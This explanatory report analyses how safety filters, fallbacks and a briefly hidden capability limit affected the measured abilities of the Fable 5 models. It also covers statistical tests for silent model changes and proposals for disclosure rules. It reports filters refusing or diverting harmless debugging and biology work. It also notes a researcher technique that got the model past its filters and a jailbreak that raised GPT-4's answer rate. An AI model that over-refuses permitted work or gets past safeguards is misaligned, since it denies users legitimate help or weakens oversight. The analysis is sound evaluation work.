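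OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone and 24.0% of all tasks, which suggests that the diverted tasks were no harder than the others. That makes it more likely that the switch itself lowered Fable 5's results. The evidence is thin, because if 35% of the 122 tasks in version 1.1 of the test were diverted, a 5-point drop on those tasks would be about two tasks. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. With 35% of tasks diverted, the overall pass rate should be 21.0%, but the testers reported 22.0%, perhaps because they counted refusals and diversions differently.

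A task can also sound dangerous without triggering the filters. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved repairing software vulnerabilities and found no refusals. At the 5% level, that rules out a refusal rate above about 1.5% on similar tasks. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. The filters in use in June evidently treated repairing a known flaw differently from at least some other security work. A tester who reports a single rate for "cybersecurity" may therefore mislead both customers who repair known flaws and those who do other security work.

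### The stricter filter of July

The tests stopped on 12 June, three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. The US government then placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

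Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. It explained that such mistakes are partly intentional, because its filters have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block anyway so that a trick that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Fable 5's margin was already the widest Anthropic had used.

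The change gave outsiders a baseline they had lacked, because anyone who had tested Fable 5 in June could run the same tasks again in July. Anthropic announced a new filter but no new model, so any difference in results would mostly reflect the filter. This comparison measures how much capability the stricter filter removed beyond what the original filters did, not how much all the filters removed together.

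The largest reported fall was on the debugging part of BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, where Fable 5's score went from 86.2 to 25.9. Only 3 of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5, and the testers scored each fallback as zero. Three perfect scores out of twelve would average 25.0 if all tasks counted equally, so the tasks probably carry different weights, and Fable 5 must have done very well on the three it received. Almost all of the fall therefore came from the filter blocking tasks, and the model seems to have been as good at debugging as before. With only 12 tasks tested, the filter's block rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

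In Arena's blind votes, Fable 5's position barely moved.

Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, found a loss between these two. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. In Integration, the half of the test that Mercor treats as construction work, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the drop came from the other half, Observability, where the model has to find faults using a running system's records. Mercor also repeated APEX-Agents, a test of work in law, banking and consulting.

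| Mercor's test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The APEX-Agents result is fairly good evidence that the stricter filter had little effect on office work. If the two versions' results differed on 14% of the test's 480 tasks, the rate Singh found on MMLU, the data would rule out a loss of more than about 3 points.

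Snorkel AI (2026) published another coding test on 7 July, which counts a solution as "tasteful" only if the code also meets design standards. Fable 5 led with 29.1%, against 25.0% for Opus 4.8. Its lead was 11.7 points on tasks that involved designing and building something new, so it must have been under 4 points on the rest. This matches Mercor's finding that the filter did not hurt performance on building tasks, but Snorkel AI had no June score for comparison, and Fable 5 may just be better at design.

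### Why the July results do not conflict

The formula for a filter with a fallback explains most of the disagreement, because the tests differed in how many requests the filter flagged and in how the testers scored the fallback.

BridgeBench used tasks that the filter flagged very often, and it scored answers from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, as zero. The loss would have been much smaller if the testers had counted those answers. The gap between the two models on BridgeBench is uncertain, but Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) puts it at about 20 points on APEX-SWE in June. If the gap on BridgeBench were the same, handing three quarters of the tasks to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the score by 15 points instead of 60.

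Mercor says blocked prompts go to Opus 4.8, so its scores appear to include that model's answers. A loss of 10.7 points, the exact difference between the averages of the two halves, would be expected if the stricter filter had diverted about half of all APEX-SWE tasks and those tasks were typical. The results therefore suggest that the filter behaved similarly on both benchmarks, even though the BridgeBench score fell by 60 points and the APEX-SWE score by about 10.

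Arena votes could stay nearly unchanged even if the filter severely hurt programmers, because debugging is only part of what visitors ask about. Suppose the new filter sent another 10% of Arena's prompts to Opus 4.8, and voters rated that model 50 points below Fable 5. Opus 4.8 would still win about 43% of votes against Fable 5, so the July version would win 49.3% of votes against the June version. Reliably detecting that difference of 5 rating points would take about 38,000 direct votes.

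Which result is most relevant depends on how a customer uses the model. A company that sends debugging requests through the API without a fallback should expect something like the BridgeBench result, and one that turns the fallback on should expect something closer to APEX-SWE. Someone who mostly chats would probably notice no difference. A developer that cited only Arena would be using the test least able to show the loss. Citing only BridgeBench would also be selective, because its scoring rule gives no credit for useful answers.

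### The August biology update

At launch, the biology filter blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic loosened it on 7 August, after rewriting the filter's constitution with advice from outside experts, describing the harmless uses in detail and retraining the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products, according to the company's own tests. People who ask about symptoms or laboratory results, or who are studying biology, should see far fewer fallbacks.

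Professional biologists may have gained very little. Fable 5 still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. An 85% reduction in fallbacks is compatible with no improvement for this group. If their requests made up 15% of the original fallbacks, Anthropic could have removed all the others and none of theirs.

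An outside tester could check the update by running GPQA again with refusals counted as failures and comparing the score with Vals AI's June result of 55.56%. A score that includes fallback answers could improve even if the filter had not changed, because Anthropic had meanwhile made Claude Opus 5 the fallback model.

The new fallback model also changed how much capability is lost when a request is flagged. In July, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 5 more than 100 points above Fable 5 on the second version of its office-work test. On such work, the fallback may give an equally good or better answer. In biology, however, Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5. With a fallback, a filter's effect on capability therefore changes whenever the developer updates either model.

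### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic, its filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and its biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

Outside results give some support to the claim of fewer false positives. Vals AI found that 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials (8.6%) needed a fallback, compared with 20.9% in Anthropic's June test of Fable 5. The test settings differed, so the comparison is rough. Vals AI's scores also imply that 16 of those 23 trials (70%) succeeded, while Fable 5.1 succeeded in 86% of the trials it handled alone.

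SRE Bench, named after the job of keeping online services running, gave a much worse result. Fable 5.1 needed a fallback on 195 of 262 tasks, or 74%. It scored 22.90% when the fallback answers counted and 10.69% when they did not. These figures imply that it solved 42% of the tasks it handled alone and 16% of those with a fallback. If Fable 5.1 would have solved 42% of the flagged tasks as well, the filters lowered its score by about 19 points. If the flagged tasks were harder, the filters lowered it by less. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is true without running Mythos 5.1 on those tasks.

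Artificial Analysis reports that the fallback models wrote about 4% of the output in its tests of Fable 5.1. This figure cannot be compared with the 8% it measured for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks. If a filter triggers near the end of a long task, the whole task counts as affected, even though the fallback model wrote only a small part of the text.

Such late interruptions are common in biology. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 reasoned better than Opus 5 when it answered, but the filters still stopped many harmless analyses. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a type of file used for gene activity data, so the filter may have reacted to the data rather than the scientist's question. A test that sends only the opening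 questions would miss these refusals.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, again share one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so the fallback rates for Fable 5.1 are only a rough guide to the new model.

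## Can outsiders detect a measure that is applied silently?

The service reports each fallback, so testers could count how often Fable 5's filters were triggered. But at launch, one of the model's safety measures gave no such notice, and outsiders learned of it from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card rather than from a test.

### The hidden limit on AI development work

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes at length Anthropic's paragraph about work that could help rivals build frontier models. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with this work, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic said the methods could include changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of specially trained weights.

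Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share, but it was still much higher than 0.03%.

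Anthropic imposed the limit because it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, and its terms of service would not stop the developers most willing to break them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later statement in which Anthropic explained why it hid the limit. Someone who sees every fallback can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible filter has to cover a wide range of requests to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives.

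In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, published on the day of the launch, the software developer Ready (2026) raised the objection that matters most for testing. Ready described training small ranking models for a travel app, and could not tell whether bad advice from Fable 5 on such work would come from a model error, an unsolvable problem or a hidden limit. Lambert objected that Anthropic was misleading its users, and suspected that the limit protected the company's lead more than anyone's safety.

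Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had good reasons to restrict this work but thought hiding the restriction was a serious mistake, because making 10% or more of organisations wonder whether Fable 5 is holding back does more harm than visibly switching to a weaker model on ten times as many requests. This seems right to me. Secrecy also weakened Anthropic's claim of few false positives, because users who don't notice a limit can't report it as a mistake, as they could with a visible fallback. Mowshowitz added that every AI company's training already inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, so Anthropic's limit was less unusual than some critics suggested.

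Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. On 10 June, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the decision and the company's apology for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic warned would mean more false positives.

Anthropic writes in the revised system card that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, with signs of apparent distress, and that the launched version did not increase those signs. Outsiders may therefore be able to detect a poorly designed hidden measure from strange output, but developers have good reason to remove such symptoms before release.

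### Why average scores could not have revealed it

Suppose the limit had made Fable 5 fail every request it affected, and Fable 5 would otherwise have solved them all. The overall score would have fallen by 0.03 points. At 5% discordance, the sample-size formula for a paired comparison gives the number of items needed to rule out a loss that small:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 / 0.0003² ≈ 3.4 million

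Lower discordance reduces the number of items needed, but even if the two models' results differed on only 1.3% of items, as they did when Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice, the test would still need about 900,000. A more realistic limit might cut success on the affected requests from 60% to 40%. The overall loss would then be 0.006 percentage points, and at 5% discordance the test would need about 86 million items.

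The items would also have to resemble Fable 5's real traffic. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing none that the limit affects, and a standard benchmark may contain none. Outsiders had no access to the same model without the limit.

### A test that could have found it

A tester who suspects a particular area can avoid the dilution by writing prompts about it. But a low score there may only mean that the prompts are hard, so the tester also needs matched prompts from a neighbouring area and must run both sets on a second model as well. For example, the tester could match a fault in a distributed training run with a fault in a distributed database, and the design of an AI chip with the design of a video chip.

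| | Suspected area | Matched prompts outside it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 55% | 75% | 20 |
| Comparison model | 60% | 65% | 5 |

In this invented example, the comparison model scores 5 points lower in the suspected area than elsewhere, and the suspected model scores 20 points lower. The extra loss is 20 − 5 = 15 points. If the suspected model were equally better or worse at everything, both of its scores would shift by the same amount, and the gap between them would stay the same.

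The test needs a manageable number of prompts. If the two models' results differ on 30% of prompts, the variance of the extra loss is about 2 × 0.30/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts in each set. Detecting a 15-point loss with 80% power would take about 165 prompts in each set, a 10-point loss about 370, and a 5-point loss about 1,500.

Comparing a model with its own earlier answers works better than comparing it with another model, because two runs of the same model differ on fewer prompts. If reruns differ on 3% of prompts and a new measure breaks another 10% of those in the suspected area, about 90 prompts in each set would be enough to detect it. But the tester must have saved answers from before the measure was added, and Fable 5 had the limit from its first day.

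A large extra loss still doesn't prove that there is a hidden measure. The suspected model may have seen less training data on AI engineering than on databases, for instance. Two additions make the result more convincing:

- The tester can present the same task in two ways, such as a faulty matrix calculation described once as part of a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. The difficulty is then the same, so a loss in only one version suggests that the subject triggered it. The comparison model should get both versions too, since wording can affect any model.
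- The tester can repeat the whole comparison in several areas where nobody suspects a limit. If extra losses of 10 points turn up there as well, a 15-point loss is not very surprising.

Scoring the answers may be the hardest part. It is easy to check whether a bug fix works, but the only sure test of advice on training a large model may be an expensive training run. The test prompts also have to look like ordinary work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. If a limit depends on who is asking as well as on the subject, a tester's new account may never trigger it.

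After the reversal, anyone who had saved Fable 5's answers from the first two days could resend the prompts and see which ones the visible filter flagged. Those prompts would be the most likely to have triggered the hidden limit, although the visible filter covers a wider area. Testers could then use the saved answers to those prompts in the comparison above.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

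Outsiders can also test for any change in a model's output, without judging whether the answers are right. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for checking companies that serve Meta's open Llama models. A company can save money by compressing the model, and customers may never learn of it.

The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from a copy of the published weights. Deliberate randomness stays on, so answers to the same prompt vary. The similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same character or token. Averaged over pairs of answers to the same prompt, the distance between the two samples is:

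distance = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

If all three similarities are 30%, the distance is zero. If answers from different samples agree at only 25% of positions, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10 points. To see whether chance could produce such a distance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time.

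With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compression or a watermark in a median of 77.4% of simulated trials. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and write that no provider saw the results before publication.

The test can also detect further training. After a Llama model was trained for 42 steps on programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. It would therefore probably detect safety training that changes a model for every request, if the tester had samples from before that training.

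A measure that affects few requests is much harder to detect this way. If a service sends a random share *s* of requests to another model, the distance is *s*² times what a complete swap would produce, so diverting 5% of requests produces 0.25% of that distance. A measure triggered by subject, like Fable 5's, produces no distance unless some test prompts are on that subject.

Later tests improve on this. The rank-based test of 2025 needs only one answer per prompt from the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester typically generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable it is to that model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed for services that divert only some requests. It looks for the few answers from a substitute model that the claimed model would be very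 unlikely to write. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift all the answers a little instead. Both tests require a copy of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for Fable 5.

For a closed model, outsiders can compare the service with its own past. Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these numbers can reveal a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two tokens, and runs them at a low temperature, which exaggerates small preferences. If the scores of the two tokens differ by *g* and the temperature is *T*, the chance of the first, leaving other tokens aside, is:

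1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

When two tokens are tied, the model has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If an update moves *g*, the gap between their logits, from 0 to 0.05, the chance of choosing the favored token rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. The method was as accurate as tests that use token probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

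None of these tests measures quality. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the difference in scores on a programming benchmark (an R² of 0.392, so one explains about 39% of the variation in the other). Their test detected a swap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, although the larger one is much more capable, but it always detected a swap between models from different families. New hardware or an improvement to the model may also set off an alarm. An alarm is best treated as a reason to run a proper capability test, ideally on prompts whose old answers the tester has kept.

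### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, many users believed that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model, both of which OpenAI still offered. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Some news outlets took these results as proof that the users were right.

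The programming result was mostly due to formatting. The June version put marks around its code that made the code display neatly in a chat window but stopped it from running. This was a real problem for any company whose software ran the answers directly. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. With only 50 problems, that is weak evidence of an improvement and no evidence of lost ability.

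The first version of the study's prime number test used only primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composites and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that both were guessing. The 84.0% comes from a revised study with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

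The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy cases. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters instead of 638. Its score therefore shows that it had stopped working through the problem, but not that it had lost the ability to do so. A yes-or-no test for a hidden limit also needs some questions where the correct answer is yes and some where it is no. Otherwise, a change in how the model guesses can look like a loss of capability.

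The same study may have detected the effect of an unannounced safety measure. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and with a well-known jailbreak the rate fell from 78% to 31%. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. GPT-4's response rate on opinion survey questions also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%. The change was easy to see because it produced refusals and because outsiders could still run the March version.

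### What Claude's users noticed first

Accidental faults can show how well a developer's own tests would catch a silent loss of capability. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes requests routed to the wrong servers, corrupted text and a fault in how the model chose its next word. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, more than 500 times the share Anthropic later estimated for Fable 5's hidden limit.

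By late August, developers were posting examples of broken code, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model. Anthropic denied this but, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, admitted that it had missed the problems for too long. The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Such complaints are also often unfounded, which is why Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this episode notable.

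In a similar case in spring 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What users or tests noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
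| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test in a broader set |

Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, and its own tests had shown a slight loss. The second got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that someone had left idle and resumed, and an ordinary benchmark run would not normally pause for an hour. The third showed no loss in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the drop only after complaints, when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran more tests.

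Small regular tests by outsiders would probably have missed the third change too, since detecting a 3-point drop at 10% discordance takes nearly 700 tasks. A tester who used only the API would have missed all three changes, however many tasks they ran, because the changes were in products built on the API.

Users had the advantage of long sessions on real work. According to the blog cozypet, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, compared 6,852 of her Claude Code sessions with her own earlier results and found a decline. Her logs are better evidence than a memory of better answers because they provide a baseline from before the change. But a user's projects also change over time, and session logs alone can't distinguish a lower effort setting from a bug that deletes reasoning.

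## What would a developer have to disclose?

In August 2026, Singh published an audit of claims that compressed models perform as well as their originals. Before starting the assessments, Singh fixed the rules and a list of 17 claims from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. Singh later dropped one claim because the quotation recorded for it did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 had a numerical margin set in advance or came with per-item outputs for the tasks it relied on.

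Ten of the claims used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept, rather than a limit chosen beforehand. Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically. Four of these lacked a sample size, a baseline or any figures beyond a chart image, and the fifth relied on a graded score for image captions, which doesn't fit a test based on right and wrong answers.

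Singh calculates that ten of the other 11 claims were tested on enough items for a 2-point margin. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. A two-sided claim would need more items than these thresholds, which also rest on estimated discordance rates. Still, the missing pieces, a margin written down beforehand and a file of results, would mostly have been easy to supply. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 claims are too few to describe the whole field.

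The audit also unintentionally shows why the margin has to be set first. Singh initially applied a margin of 2 points to every claim and found one test that was too small. Although the tests never changed, the number judged too small rose to five under a second reading of the audit's rules, which used each source's largest reported loss as its margin. The count fell to four when Singh excluded a claim for another reason, and returned to one when Singh withdrew the second reading.

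### The five-line standard

Singh proposes that a developer support such a claim with five lines of information. These also apply to safety measures, but they need some additions because a safeguarded model often lacks the obvious baseline that a compressed model has.

| Singh's standard | Addition for a safety measure |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | Name the baseline, the tasks and the mix of requests, and say how refusals and fallback answers count |
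| Run the paired test at that margin | Run it separately on requests the measure is likely to affect |
| Report the discordance rate beside the score difference | For a filter, report the share of requests flagged and the loss on them |
| Give the sample size and the size required | Estimate discordance from a pilot with the actual measure |
| Release per-item outputs | Mark every refusal and fallback |

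One of Singh's own experiments shows how much the five lines add. Two compressed versions of the same model answered 1,000 GSM8K problems, and the second scored 0.58 points lower. An ordinary report would give only that difference, but the same run also provides the other figures. 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the first version, and 8.5% only by the second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.3, and a 2-point margin would have required 2,730 problems.

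A disclosure rule also has to define what counts as a claim. Singh looked at six model cards in which one publisher offered the same kind of evidence. In three, the publisher claimed equivalence in a sentence; in two, it only put the scores side by side; and in one, it made the claim only in a table cell. A developer could avoid a rule that covered only sentences by deleting the sentence, so the rule should also cover any pair of scores that a developer publishes for readers to compare.

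### Disclosure for safety training

For safety training, the most useful disclosure is access to the baseline model, as weights or through an API. The developer should say whether the baseline is an earlier version, a helpful-only model or a separate model given equal training, and list every way it differs from the released model other than the safety training.

The developer should also disclose how many safety examples it used, how much computing it used on each model, how many versions it trained and how it chose the one it released. The last two matter because training results vary by chance. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of them, changing only the sample of text that guided the compression reversed which method scored higher. A developer that trained five safeguarded models and one baseline could easily report a lucky result,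 even without meaning to mislead.

Per-item outputs need a little more than a list of right and wrong answers. A useful file has one row per attempt, with these fields:

- an identifier for the item, and for its group if several items share a passage
- a fingerprint of the exact prompt, which is a short code that changes if any character of the prompt changes
- the model version and the attempt number
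- the answer, its score, and whether the model refused

The fingerprint guards against comparing scores from different test items, a mistake that total scores don't reveal. Singh matched records from a public leaderboard and found that some compressed models shared no test items with their originals, so the difference between their scores was not a paired comparison. Singh discarded any comparison in which fewer than 99% of the prompts matched.

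Such a file is only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items. If the questions are secret or the answers dangerous, the developer can leave out the text. Outsiders can still run the paired test using the identifiers, fingerprints and scores, but they can't check the scoring.

### Disclosure for filters

A single trigger rate for a filter is of little use to most customers, as the wide range of rates for Fable 5 showed. The developer should break the rate down by subject and by user group, and state whether it counts requests, sessions or tasks. Estimating each rate doesn't take much data. If a filter flags 300 of 1,000 independent requests from virologists, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 27% to 33%. Requests from the same person tend to be alike, so the sample should include many people.

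A trigger rate includes correct flags, so the developer also has to report false positives on a public set of harmless requests. If a filter flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, that rules out only false-positive rates above about 1.2%, at the 5% level. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no flags. A developer can also tune its filter to a public set. An outside tester can check for this by writing a second, unpublished set from the same instructions and comparing the false-positive rates on the two sets.

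Every figure needs a version date, because *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes what any score for a filtered model measures as "a moving target". A public log of changes to the filter would help, especially if each entry gave the trigger rate before and after the change on a fixed set of requests. Keeping the old filter available for a few weeks would be better still, because outsiders could run the comparison themselves.

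Finally, each response should carry a machine-readable signal stating whether a safety measure acted, the broad subject that triggered it, which model wrote which part of the answer, and the filter's version. Fable 5 already supplies some of this, though not always in the response itself. The signal also has to cover measures that weaken an answer without refusing. Otherwise, responses affected by a limit like the one Anthropic hid in June would appear unaffected.

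### Settings and unfavourable results

For both kinds of safety measure, the developer would have to disclose all the test settings: the prompts, the scoring program, the tools, the amount of computing, the time limit and the number of attempts. When Singh tried five changes of settings on one small model, each change altered which items the model got right by 0.84 to 1.59 times as much as replacing it with a compressed version did.

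A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, suggests a workable disclosure rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI used its latest API and two additional settings to get a better score than the test's organisers had. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general settings that every API user can choose, but not software built for the test. He considered different settings acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost. A claim that a safety measure doesn't reduce capability should meet a stricter standard, since the developer can run the model with and without the measure under the same settings.

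The developer should also publish every result, including the unfavourable ones. Outsiders can check that it has done so only if they know which tests it planned. A developer that wants to keep its plan private until the tests are over can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan first and the plan itself afterwards. If it changed the plan in between, the published version won't match the fingerprint. The developer could still run the tests before writing the plan, so an outside organisation should choose at least some of the tests.

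### Checking a claim without publishing everything

Some of this material is too dangerous or valuable to publish. Releasing Mythos 5 without its filters, for example, would give the public the capabilities that the filters are meant to withhold. Outsiders have at least four ways to check a claim in such cases.

| Arrangement | What can stay private | What the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers use both configurations | The weights | The choice of testers, and that the baseline is genuine |
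| An auditor inspects the developer's records and systems | The weights, answers and training details | The auditor's skill and independence |
| A third party holds the test | The test items, if the developer keeps no copy | The test's owner, and that the developer doesn't recognise the items |
| Secure hardware runs the models | The weights and the test items | The chip's maker, and that the baseline is a fair one |

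For a filter, the most practical arrangement is probably to give vetted testers access to the model with and without the filter. The testers can partly check that the unfiltered baseline is genuine by sending ordinary requests to it and to the public product. The filter should not affect those requests, so the two sets of answers should be statistically indistinguishable. This check does not work for safety training, which may change any answer.

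An auditor can see more than a tester, including the versions that the developer tried and rejected. But the public gets only the auditor's verdict, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The audit report should therefore give at least the margin, the sample size, the counts of losses and gains, and who paid for the audit.

Secure hardware could reduce how much the tester has to trust the developer. Before the test, the developer publishes fingerprints of both models' weights and of the filter. A protected area of the chip loads a model, computes its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The tester checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one, and can then send encrypted items that only the protected area can read. This proves which model ran, but not that the baseline is the right one, since a developer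 could publish the fingerprint of a deliberately weakened model. It also doesn't prove that customers get the same model, unless the hardware signs their answers too. Large models run across many chips, all of which would need this protection.

### Secrecy on both sides

Testers' need to keep their questions secret can prevent a test even when the developer is willing to allow it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, verifies scores on tasks it doesn't publish. To test a closed model, it has to send some of those tasks to the developer's servers, so it requires every developer to agree not to keep the data. Because Anthropic retained Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

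Anthropic wanted the records partly to detect attacks, while ARC Prize had to consider that a developer might train on stored tasks, perhaps by accident, which would make high scores mean little. The tasks are also expensive to replace. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, and at least two people solved each task the foundation kept.

The dispute didn't keep later models off the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Results* includes scores for Fable 5.2, listed under its November release date. As a possible compromise in such cases, the developer could exempt a vetted tester's account from retention, and the tester could keep the records and hand them over only if there are signs of an attack. But to check a claim that a safety measure doesn't reduce capability, ARC Prize would also have needed access to Mythos 5 on the same terms.

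### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules come closest to giving outsiders a baseline. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, according to a statement by its drafters that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

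In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model. Someone checking a claim that a safety measure doesn't reduce capability needs both versions. For evaluations before release, the Code calls 20 business days adequate in most cases. It also bars signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and a rule like that would have met ARC Prize's objection.

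But the Code provides all of this only for assessing systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a developer could refuse an evaluator who wanted to test whether a filter hampers vaccine research. The introductory text encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but no later commitment requires a developer to measure such a reduction.

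Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the test methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples may reveal a formatting fault, but they are far too few for a paired test, which compares results on the same questions with and without the safety measure. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information.

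The Code contains its own equivalence claim. A developer can avoid some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code instructs developers to allow for measurement error but doesn't specify how many points are negligible.

### What US law requires

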